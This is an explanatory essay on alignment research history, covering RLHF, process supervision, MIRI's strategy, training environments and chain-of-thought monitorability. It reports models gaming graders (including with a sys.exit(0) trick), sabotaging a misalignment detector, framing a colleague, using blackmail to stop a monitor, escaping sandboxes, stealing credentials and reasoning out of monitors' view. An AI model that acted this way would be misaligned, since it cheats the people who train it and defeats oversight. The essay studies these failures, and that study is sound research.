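The harder methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for have made less progress. Ngo thinks they more or less never came. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is more positive. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing it than he had hoped.

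Christiano had expected task-splitting methods and debate between AI systems to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He now thinks he was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this the best argument against the value of his early work, since alignment researchers could have studied methods suited to small models while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

### Did RLHF make chatbots profitable sooner?

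RLHF also prompted the field's most detailed argument about whether safety research advances AI capabilities. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and, by one estimate, had 100 million monthly users two months later. It also set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF made ChatGPT's success possible, alignment researchers helped start that race.

Christiano thinks the effect was small. He believes fine-tuning on good written dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that someone would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early training of language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argued that holding back would have created an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress is more abrupt once they notice.

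Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this argument took place, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Good example dialogues are laborious to write, and they give developers less control over what a chatbot must not say. He saw this lack of control as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed, and both thought $10 billion could be 2–5% of a year's investment in AI. Christiano estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks. Neither estimate separates the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of ChatGPT.

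Ngo objects more to the reasoning than to the numbers. People at OpenAI could say that another company would build a chatbot if they didn't, but the people most likely to build one at DeepMind and Anthropic were also alignment researchers, who could say the same. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led Sparrow. Ngo also points out that people have used the overhang argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves little to slow progress later.

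A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if RLHF was inevitable, his work on it must have been neutral overall. Christiano answered that most scientists have an effect mainly by doing something sooner and in a different way. That's fair, but starting earlier brings forward the harm as well as the benefit.

Settling the dispute would require knowing how much RLHF added to the product and how long other companies would have taken to develop it. InstructGPT's famous comparison is less informative about the size of RLHF's effect than it seems, because the losing 175-billion-weight model was GPT-3 without fine-tuning on written answers. The result therefore measures the combined effect of that fine-tuning and RLHF. Ngo, who cites the comparison against Christiano, mistakenly describes the losing model as one that OpenAI had already fine-tuned this way. In the same study, RLHF also outperformed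 fine-tuning on written answers alone at the same model size.

The people arguing on LessWrong looked at other natural experiments on the effects of RLHF. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers, then used RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, though the two models may also have had different training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened users and apparently had no RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

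LIMA provided a cleaner test in May 2023. Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Evaluators judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. This supports Christiano on everyday answers. But average quality is a poor guide to the worst things a chatbot will say when users provoke it, which a company also has to worry about.

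There is less evidence on whether RLHF made commercial chatbots arrive sooner. By early 2022, Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, which it had fine-tuned without reinforcement learning and had not released to the general public. If Google held back for business reasons, OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT mattered more than RLHF did. But if Google couldn't trust what LaMDA would say, RLHF may have removed the main obstacle to release. Overall, the evidence is consistent with RLHF improving ordinary quality modestly and control by more. Those gains probably did make commercial chatbots arrive sooner, but nobody has shown by how much. A company could measure the gains directly by offering the same model with and without RLHF in the same interface, after spending equally on data for each version, and comparing how many users stay and how often the model misbehaves.

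### Rewarding the steps

In 2022, other alignment researchers were promoting a different default, which was to reward a model for sound reasoning steps and not only for results. Ought, a small nonprofit lab, brought the idea to wider attention, although *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it mainly to Christiano. Ought summarized its position in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which contrasts systems trained end to end on final results with systems built from tasks that a person can understand and check.

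Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would be good for her. A developer could train a network on users' ratings of its answers. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) instead suggests a system that searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discards the unreliable ones and combines the rest, with feedback on every step. Ought preferred this approach because some results, such as the long-term effects of a policy, may take decades to arrive, which leaves nothing to train on. It also argued that a capable system rewarded for results will eventually find ways to make them look good.

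Ought also recognized that training on outcomes might prevail over feedback on steps, because end-to-end training almost always improves whatever measure developers choose and had already beaten more structured systems in vision and language. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for rewarding outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps. Ought still thought either approach could prevail, and that good early results could change the labs' habits.

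Two teams soon compared the approaches on mathematics. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used school word problems. Models that learned only from final answers got about as many answers wrong as models that learned from steps, and needed less labelling, but they more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. The team's best methods improved on the previous best results, cutting the share of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

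Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder competition problems, and their results favoured feedback on steps more clearly. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model chose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. Training on steps rather than final answers therefore reduced failures by about a fifth.

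However, Lightman's team used the reward models only to pick among finished solutions. They did not train the solver against the reward models, so it had no chance to learn their flaws. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* added that nobody knew how far the findings would generalise beyond mathematics.

Despite these results and support inside a leading lab, step-by-step rewards did not become the default for reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024 but published little about how it assigned rewards. DeepSeek gave much more detail about its R1 models in January 2025. It rewarded R1-Zero only for a correct final result and the required format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found that they are hard to define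 in general reasoning and hard to check automatically, and that the solver learned to exploit the reward model.

Cost explains much of this, because a program can check millions of final answers for almost nothing, whereas Lightman's team had to pay people to read each step. As with Hooker's hardware lottery, the method that made best use of a cheap and plentiful resource won. Alignment researchers had arrived early, worked inside the right companies and published a better result, but they could not make checking each step cheap.

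The idea survives in narrower forms. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* links it to "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA), a 2025 method that rewards each action according to an overseer's judgement of where it will lead, regardless of what actually happens. Researchers have also become more wary of rewarding written reasoning, since a model trained this way can learn to write acceptable steps while pursuing something else. Ought's default might therefore have created safety problems too.

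### MIRI's bet against deep learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made the opposite choice and tried to do without deep learning. It did announce in 2016 that half of its research team, three people, would spend at least a year on the alignment of advanced machine learning systems (MIRI, 2016), but by 2018 it had placed its main hope in other approaches.

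In MIRI's *2018 update*, its director, Nate Soares, described a search for new foundations for AI that would replace gradient descent, the weight-adjusting method behind deep learning. MIRI expected that an advanced system built on principles like today's would be "too opaque to align in practice", however much anyone improved its robustness. Its researchers wanted methods that were understandable from the start. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and kept the details of their research secret by default.

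MIRI was not trying to match deep learning on speed or ease of use, and Soares said its algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He hoped the understanding they produced would reach whoever built advanced AI. But a company would have had to give up a lot of performance to adopt such methods, so even successful research might not have influenced practice.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Because most of the research is still unpublished, outsiders can't judge which explanation is right.

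The people involved now disagree about how to judge the attempt. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, still considers it the right bet. MIRI's leaders have stopped supporting Agent Foundations, their older mathematical research on reasoning and decision-making. A colleague explained in a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) that the leaders no longer had enough hope in that research, and that the organisation now focuses on making a halt to AI development more likely.

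In the discussion of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), Ngo argues that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" because it began with understanding intelligence, so its failure did little damage, while the labs spent heavily on systems they didn't understand. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the field, replied that the plan would have been far more dangerous had its early steps gone well, because MIRI had once planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI. Ngo is still interested in MIRI's kind of theory, but as a way to align neural networks, not replace them. On that view, MIRI's mistake was tying the theory to a paradigm nobody else was going to use.

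### Judging from a few famous cases

These episodes are on record because they involved leading labs or unusually candid organisations. Researchers have rarely written papers about joining a small architecture team, failing to persuade it to change its logging, and leaving. RLHF is the most visible success, so an estimate of an early entrant's chances based on it would be far too optimistic.

We also cannot observe how the same years would have gone without these researchers. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. If so, even a wiser group of researchers might have left a similar record, and Ngo's history would be weaker evidence of bad judgement than he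 thinks.

Finally, a method can spread without making AI safer. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models with RLHF and gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users excessively. The company said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

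*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that models have arguably passed the point where people can reliably supervise them, yet alignment has kept improving when it might have stalled as RLHF became less effective. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, warned in Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

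## Can safety researchers shape how AI agents are trained by working on training environments?

The leading AI labs already train agents in environments, so a safety researcher's main difficulty is getting access to that work. The labs make many of the important choices themselves, and the choices open to outsiders may matter less for safety.

### One bug and eight attempts

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a small program that handles dates. The environment contains the program's code from just before a human programmer fixed the bug, and runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where the agent shouldn't be able to damage anything else. The agent's instructions are to fix a crash caused by the date 29 February, after which the tests should pass. The agent has tools to read files, edit them and run commands.

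In a typical attempt, the agent reproduces the crash, finds a faulty leap-year rule, edits it and stops. The grader then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the test program finishes without reporting a failure, and 0 otherwise.

The model makes several attempts at the same task. Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an *advantage*:

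(reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

One of eight attempts might repair the leap-year rule, while six fail and one puts the command `sys.exit(0)` near the top of the code. That command ends the program and reports success before the tests check anything. A grader that only looks for reported failures gives this attempt a reward of 1 too, so the algorithm reinforces the trick as strongly as the repair. Over many tasks, the trick has an advantage because it works on almost any bug, whereas every repair is different. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models in an environment with flaws like this. By the end of training, the models that discovered such tricks were using them in nearly every attempt.

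A developer who can detect the trick has several ways to treat it, which give these advantages:

| Treatment of the trick | Genuine repair | Trick | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward of 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Left out of training | +2.45 | none | −0.41 |
| Penalty of −1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

*Steering RL Training* compared defences against reward hacking and found that penalizing attempts flagged by a detector worked better than leaving them out of training. When the detector was less accurate, though, penalties also hurt coding performance more than leaving attempts out did. The model sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the detector.

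Graders can also reject good work. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training agents, describes tests that require a particular error message or internal function name. An agent that fixes a bug in a different but equally correct way scores 0, and training then discourages that fix.

The developer could leave the grader unchanged and add "do not tamper with the tests" to the instruction. This may make tampering rarer at first. But if the grader still rewards it, training will reinforce disobeying an instruction as well as cheating.

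A log of every command and edit doesn't change the reward, but it lets an auditor tell a real repair from a trick that earns the same score. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built an agent to read such logs for SWE-bench Pro, a test drawn from real software projects. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

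### Who buys environments

Labs buy environments from specialised startups and from older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which can quickly find many people to write tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is still small next to the cost of computing, since OpenAI's projected bill for research computing in 2026 is about $19 billion.

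Buyers of training environments have a commercial reason to worry about reward hacking. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Most tasks cost less than that to buy, so a task with a broken grader can waste more than its own price. The interviewees said the hardest part of growing was quality control. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check that they aren't just getting a language model to write the tasks. One lab researcher complained that vendors often use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

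A safety-minded vendor can make a living because labs already want graders that are hard to cheat. That demand also makes her easier to replace, since a competitor with no interest in safety would have good reason to sell robust graders if she didn't. Her improvements may not spread either, because labs can pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment. Some vendors don't know whether a customer uses their product for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for the model to imitate.

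Labs are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, but investors still see room for an independent supplier. Intel Capital's *Our Investment in Prime Intellect* announces a $130 million funding round for the company, led by Radical Ventures, and presents its platform as a future "default open stack" for training and running models.

### Interfaces are hardening faster than rewards

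OpenEnv, the open-source project that adopted Gym's reset() and step() calls, began as a partnership between Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*. A committee took over its coordination in June 2026. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* now lists 11 members, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Prime Intellect but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

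OpenEnv sets a standard for how to package an environment and how other software connects to it. Developers package each environment with Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and connect to it over ordinary web protocols. OpenEnv also supports MCP, so an agent can use the same tools in training and in a real product. Each compatible environment makes compatible training software more useful, and vice versa.

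Prime Intellect's July release shows how far standardisation has gone. It combines about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections, including roughly 198,000 programming tasks and 137,600 web search tasks. Each collection came with its own packaging, scoring scripts and faults. Prime Intellect gave them all one interface but kept each collection's original scoring method.

Prime Intellect did impose some rules that bear on safety. An agent works in the same sandbox as the grader, so it may be able to read anything stored there. Two of the collections, R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, had left tests or grading scripts where an agent could find them. Prime Intellect now hides this material until the attempt is over. The company calls this a mitigation, not a guarantee, and plans to move grading into a separate sandbox.

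Prime Intellect also checked that the tests for many of the programming tasks fail on the unchanged code and pass once the original programmer's fix is in place. Only 2,232 of Multi-SWE's 4,703 training tasks passed both checks. The company publishes the tasks it removed so others can check its decisions.

Neither check would catch the sys.exit(0) trick. In the date example, the tests correctly fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code, but the grader is still easy to fool. A third check could run known cheats and require them all to fail. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea by deliberately building detectable hacks into environments, so that evaluators can measure how often an agent uses them. Hugging Face lists automatic measurement of environment quality among OpenEnv's next steps, and a safety researcher could propose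 tests with known cheats while the design is still open.

Each lab decides its rewards and mix of tasks internally, and these can matter a great deal. When Anthropic was training Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmless behaviour were chats in which the model had no tools. Its researchers later added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the users' requests and varied the background instructions. To their surprise, this substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model acted as an agent. An outsider could hardly have spotted the gap, since labs rarely publish their task mix, but a team inside the company could fix it without asking anyone else to change their methods.

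### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a broken grader can damage a model's behavior beyond programming tests, which makes it more than a commercial problem. They told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, either through hints in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic programming environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The possible cheats included the sys.exit(0) trick, an object that compares as equal to anything, and a file that changes the test report to "passed".

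The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how it cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time by building a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted in programming work.

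This is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect earlier in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat even when their instructions described the tricks and asked them not to use them. Misalignment was much less consistent. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. A model that had learned the tricks from its instructions did this 27% of the time, and one that had learned them from documents did it 65%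 of the time. On most other tests, the rates stayed in single digits. Another attempt, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found cheating but no egregious misalignment.

Jose and Stastny had more success with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, such as whether the model uses blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor. The score rose as the model learned to cheat and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to.

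Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker open models may not associate cheating with bad character in the way Claude does, so learning to cheat would be less likely to make them behave badly in general. Their setup also offered only three hacks, which a model could memorise without developing a general tendency to look for exploits. Both explanations fit the results, but nobody has yet tested them properly.

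A later Anthropic experiment came closer to a real training run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, it attacked even after describing the target as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

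But when there was no obvious grader, the model appeared aligned. Its creators found no sign of self-preservation or sabotaged research, unlike in the 2025 model. The earlier model seemed to have acquired a generally bad character, whereas this one seemed ready to do almost anything for a high score but otherwise behaved well. This kind of failure may be harder to catch because ordinary alignment tests often don't give the model a score to maximize. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what their grader will reward, though that is far milder than attacking someone's servers.

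Anthropic deliberately left its usual protections out of the later experiment, so the results show what flawed environments can cause, not how often released models behave this way. These results and the mixed replications suggest that grader quality matters most for large models trained at scale, which outsiders can't train.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

Blocking every hack in thousands of environments is difficult. With *inoculation prompting*, the developer instead tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or even asks for it. People then use the finished model without that instruction.

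In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any special instruction, the model picked up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general habits.

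Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the technique to train a model on code that cheats on tests. When the training instructions asked for cheating, the resulting model wrote genuine solutions to ordinary requests. Across their experiments, the instructions that best drew out a bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent the model from learning it. A developer can therefore choose an instruction before training, with little compute, although the correlation is noisy.

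MacDiarmid's team used the technique in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. Adding one line reduced misalignment by 75–90%, though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. Strict warnings against cheating led to the most misalignment. This fits the date example, where a warning makes the same rewarded trick disobedient.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit of inoculation prompts. They told models that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, and the models that learned to cheat under this instruction scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues got a less clear result. On two tests, the runs with the most misalignment were ones that used inoculation prompts. However, they tried this on only one small model, using a training setting that may have suppressed misalignment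 in every run.

Inoculation prompting can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with inoculation prompts. The models passed standard tests, but the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the one from training, sometimes even if the two had opposite meanings. The effect was weaker when the examples included reasoning or came from the model itself. Both are likely when labs train models with reinforcement learning, so production models may be less affected than these.

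Jose's earlier post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* is also discouraging, since none of the prompts he had tried on a set of more realistic hacks cleanly reduced misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and they note that a developer has to know about a bad behaviour before inoculating against it.

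Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be inoculated once, before any later training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. The model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to how later training would change it.

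Anthropic nonetheless uses inoculation prompting in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks that its other defences miss, according to The Decoder. Jose and Stastny write that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should think and behave, explicitly includes the technique. "Backstop" is a fair description, because a model that cheats without becoming malicious still gives its user a program that doesn't work.

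### The argument about safety-minded environment companies

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research training programme, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should encourage more people to start organisations. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the dispute over learning from human preferences, replied that young founders would by default sell "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments to big labs. He guessed that this would make things worse, but wasn't confident.

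Another commenter considered such environments net positive, but a worse use of time than most technical safety work for people who know the field well. They argued that if AI behaved better in ordinary ways, deliberate misbehavior would be easier to detect. Current models write insecure code so often that catching one doing it reveals almost nothing about its motives. If models rarely did this by accident, each case would be more suspicious, and developers could set their monitors to react to smaller signs of trouble. Models that flatter and mislead less might also be more useful in alignment research, where mistakes are hard to spot.

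Habryka agreed that some environments might help, particularly those designed for monitoring, but he expected most environments with a safety label to be ordinary capability training. His example was a company that trains a model to navigate Wikipedia, says this reduces hallucinations and calls it safety work.

Market evidence mostly supports his prediction about incentives. Buyers look for skills that are valuable and easy to measure, and one founder told Barber and Denain that office work was about to "explode" as a source of demand. Prime Intellect's own success stories involve skills of this kind. Its *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and Nvidia built 2,500 office tasks, and that about 11 hours of training on them raised a model's score on an automation test from 34.0% to 57.7%. That is a large capability side effect for one project. Kidd could name only two environment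 or dataset startups that had come out of the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka answered that the business had only just become profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow.

The commenter who favoured such work worried instead that good environments would make AI companies look more competent and less dangerous than they are, because some failures that might have alarmed the public would never happen. The commenter still thought it a poor strategy to withhold easy improvements so that companies look bad, especially for someone who, like them, thinks careful use of ordinary methods will more likely than not be enough. They also expected that, even without help, companies would build the environments that are best for publicity. Researchers can also show what the protections are hiding by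 training a model without them, as Qi and colleagues later did.

That reply works better for lab staff than for the public. An engineer can learn from a controlled experiment exactly which flaw caused a failure, but a legislator may pay more attention to an accident. The two sides also seem to have had different products in mind. An environment that trains an agent to admit when it has failed a task could also reduce deception in other settings, and a seller could measure that reduction before making claims about safety. If the agent only gets better at the task itself, Habryka's description is right.

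### What outsiders have changed

Selling environments is the most direct way to influence a lab's training, and Nvidia's 2,500 tasks show that a vendor can change a model's capabilities. There is much less public evidence that a vendor has made a frontier model safer. Confidential contracts would hide some successes, but they also prevent anyone from checking a vendor's claims.

Open standards offer less money but more visibility. Bounties and a residency programme helped Prime Intellect expand its public Environments Hub to more than 400 environments within two months. Some of the bounties are for people who have never built an environment. The company then used environments built for the hub to train INTELLECT-3, an open model with 106 billion weights, according to the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*. An outsider's grader can therefore shape a real model. Prime Intellect's decision to hide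 grading material also protects everyone who uses its versions of R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, including those who had not thought about the problem. Neither example shows influence on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Auditors can work without a lab's permission when the tasks are public. Cursor, for example, changed the conditions of a well-known test and showed how much the scores depended on them. It's harder to know whether any lab then repaired its private training environments, because labs seldom announce such repairs.

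Published findings have the clearest record of influence. Tan's team, mainly from universities and independent institutes, published a paper on inoculation prompting in October 2025, and by November Anthropic said it was using the technique on Claude. Tan's team can't take all the credit, because Wichers and his colleagues developed the same idea at the same time through Anthropic's fellowship programme, with an Anthropic researcher as a co-author. But Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment independently, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for it in its own environments.

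None of these researchers needed to start work before the conventions were fixed. A lab can add a sentence to its training instructions at any time, without waiting for its vendors or competitors, so having convincing experimental evidence mattered more than starting early.

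## Did early action keep the reasoning of new architectures readable?

A lab has to choose a model's architecture before it spends months on pre-training, so early action should matter more for architectures than for training environments. In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them from rival labs, asked developers to consider how new architectures would affect the ability to read a model's reasoning. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than the model before it. People who signed the request now disagree about the cause.

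### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer's layers run in order, and each can use what earlier layers computed about the current word and the words before it, but nothing from a later layer. Only the finished word gets from the last layer back to the first, where the model reads it before producing the next one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the text these words form as the model's working memory. Any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through this text.

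Predicting what a computer program will do is often a task of this kind. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can work through one instruction. Each pass through the network then covers 100 instructions and ends with the model writing one word. A program of 1,000 instructions takes ten passes, so the model has to write nine words before its answer.

With recurrent depth, some of the layers run more than once per word. If the designer repeats the middle 60 layers, the numbers change as follows:

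| Runs of the middle 60 layers | Steps possible per word | Words needed before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loop) | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 160 | 6 |
| 4 | 280 | 3 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0 |

These figures are minimums, because a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits of information and a real model usually needs many words to record its progress. But the table shows that more loops gradually reduce the need to write. A model that runs its middle layers twice still has to write down most long reasoning, while one that runs them 16 times could solve this problem without writing down any reasoning.

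Loops are attractive because the repeated layers share weights, so a developer can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. A model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in February 2025 has eight layers, but it can run the middle four 32 times, which makes it as deep as an ordinary network of 132 layers. Shibo Hao and colleagues had already gone further in December 2024 with a model that could feed its internal numbers straight into the next step without choosing a word, so it had no fixed limit on silent reasoning. Researchers often use the term *neuralese* for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

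In March 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah proposed measuring where a design falls on this scale by its *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. The middle column of the table above gives this length for the simplified example.

### The request of July 2025

OpenAI had tried to protect readable reasoning from the start. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company saw the value of monitoring while developing its first reasoning models. In September 2024, it hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable, which can teach a model to conceal what it is doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March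 2025) showed that an older model, GPT-4o, could catch o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions.

Korbak and his 40 co-authors, who included Pachocki, wanted other developers to protect readable reasoning too. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several independent organisations, but signed as individuals. They argued that monitoring works because models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, and tend to do so on easier ones even when they don't have to. The first reason is a much firmer basis for safety, because models can stop writing down reasoning when they don't need to.

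The paper listed several ways developers could lose this advantage. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift from ordinary English. Developers might reward the reasoning itself, as in the process supervision that Ought had promoted. Training on final answers might also indirectly change how the model reasons. New architectures might let models reason without writing, and the paper cited the work of Hao and Geiping as examples.

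Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the *system card* that accompanies a new model, and take them into account when training and releasing models. On architecture, they said only that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning people couldn't monitor, and record their decision in the system card if they released it. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods. Their recommendations set no limit that a company could clearly break.

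More work followed before Astra appeared. In October, Schulz (2025) published a plan for arguing that a model is safe because people can monitor its reasoning. A developer would first show that the model isn't dangerous when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous ability that depends on writing it out. Schulz named neuralese as one of two main threats to this argument. In November, Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, gave a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, which again listed a shift to latent reasoning among the dangers.

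OpenAI published its own tests in December, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), five months after the request. It followed them in March 2026 with *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. That result was reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request would probably find it hard to hide anything there. AISI was less optimistic in May, when it drew on 25 expert interviews for a report whose summary asks, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

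### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model would reveal less of its thinking because of a technique that improved its performance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had signed the 2025 paper, said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

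OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability and reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, describes how OpenAI tested this. The company gave Astra tasks on which it might misbehave and asked a second model to monitor it for misbehaviour. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor caught.

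Monitors given everything, including the reasoning, did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This is partly because Astra writes less. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, so the decline is specific to the reasoning.

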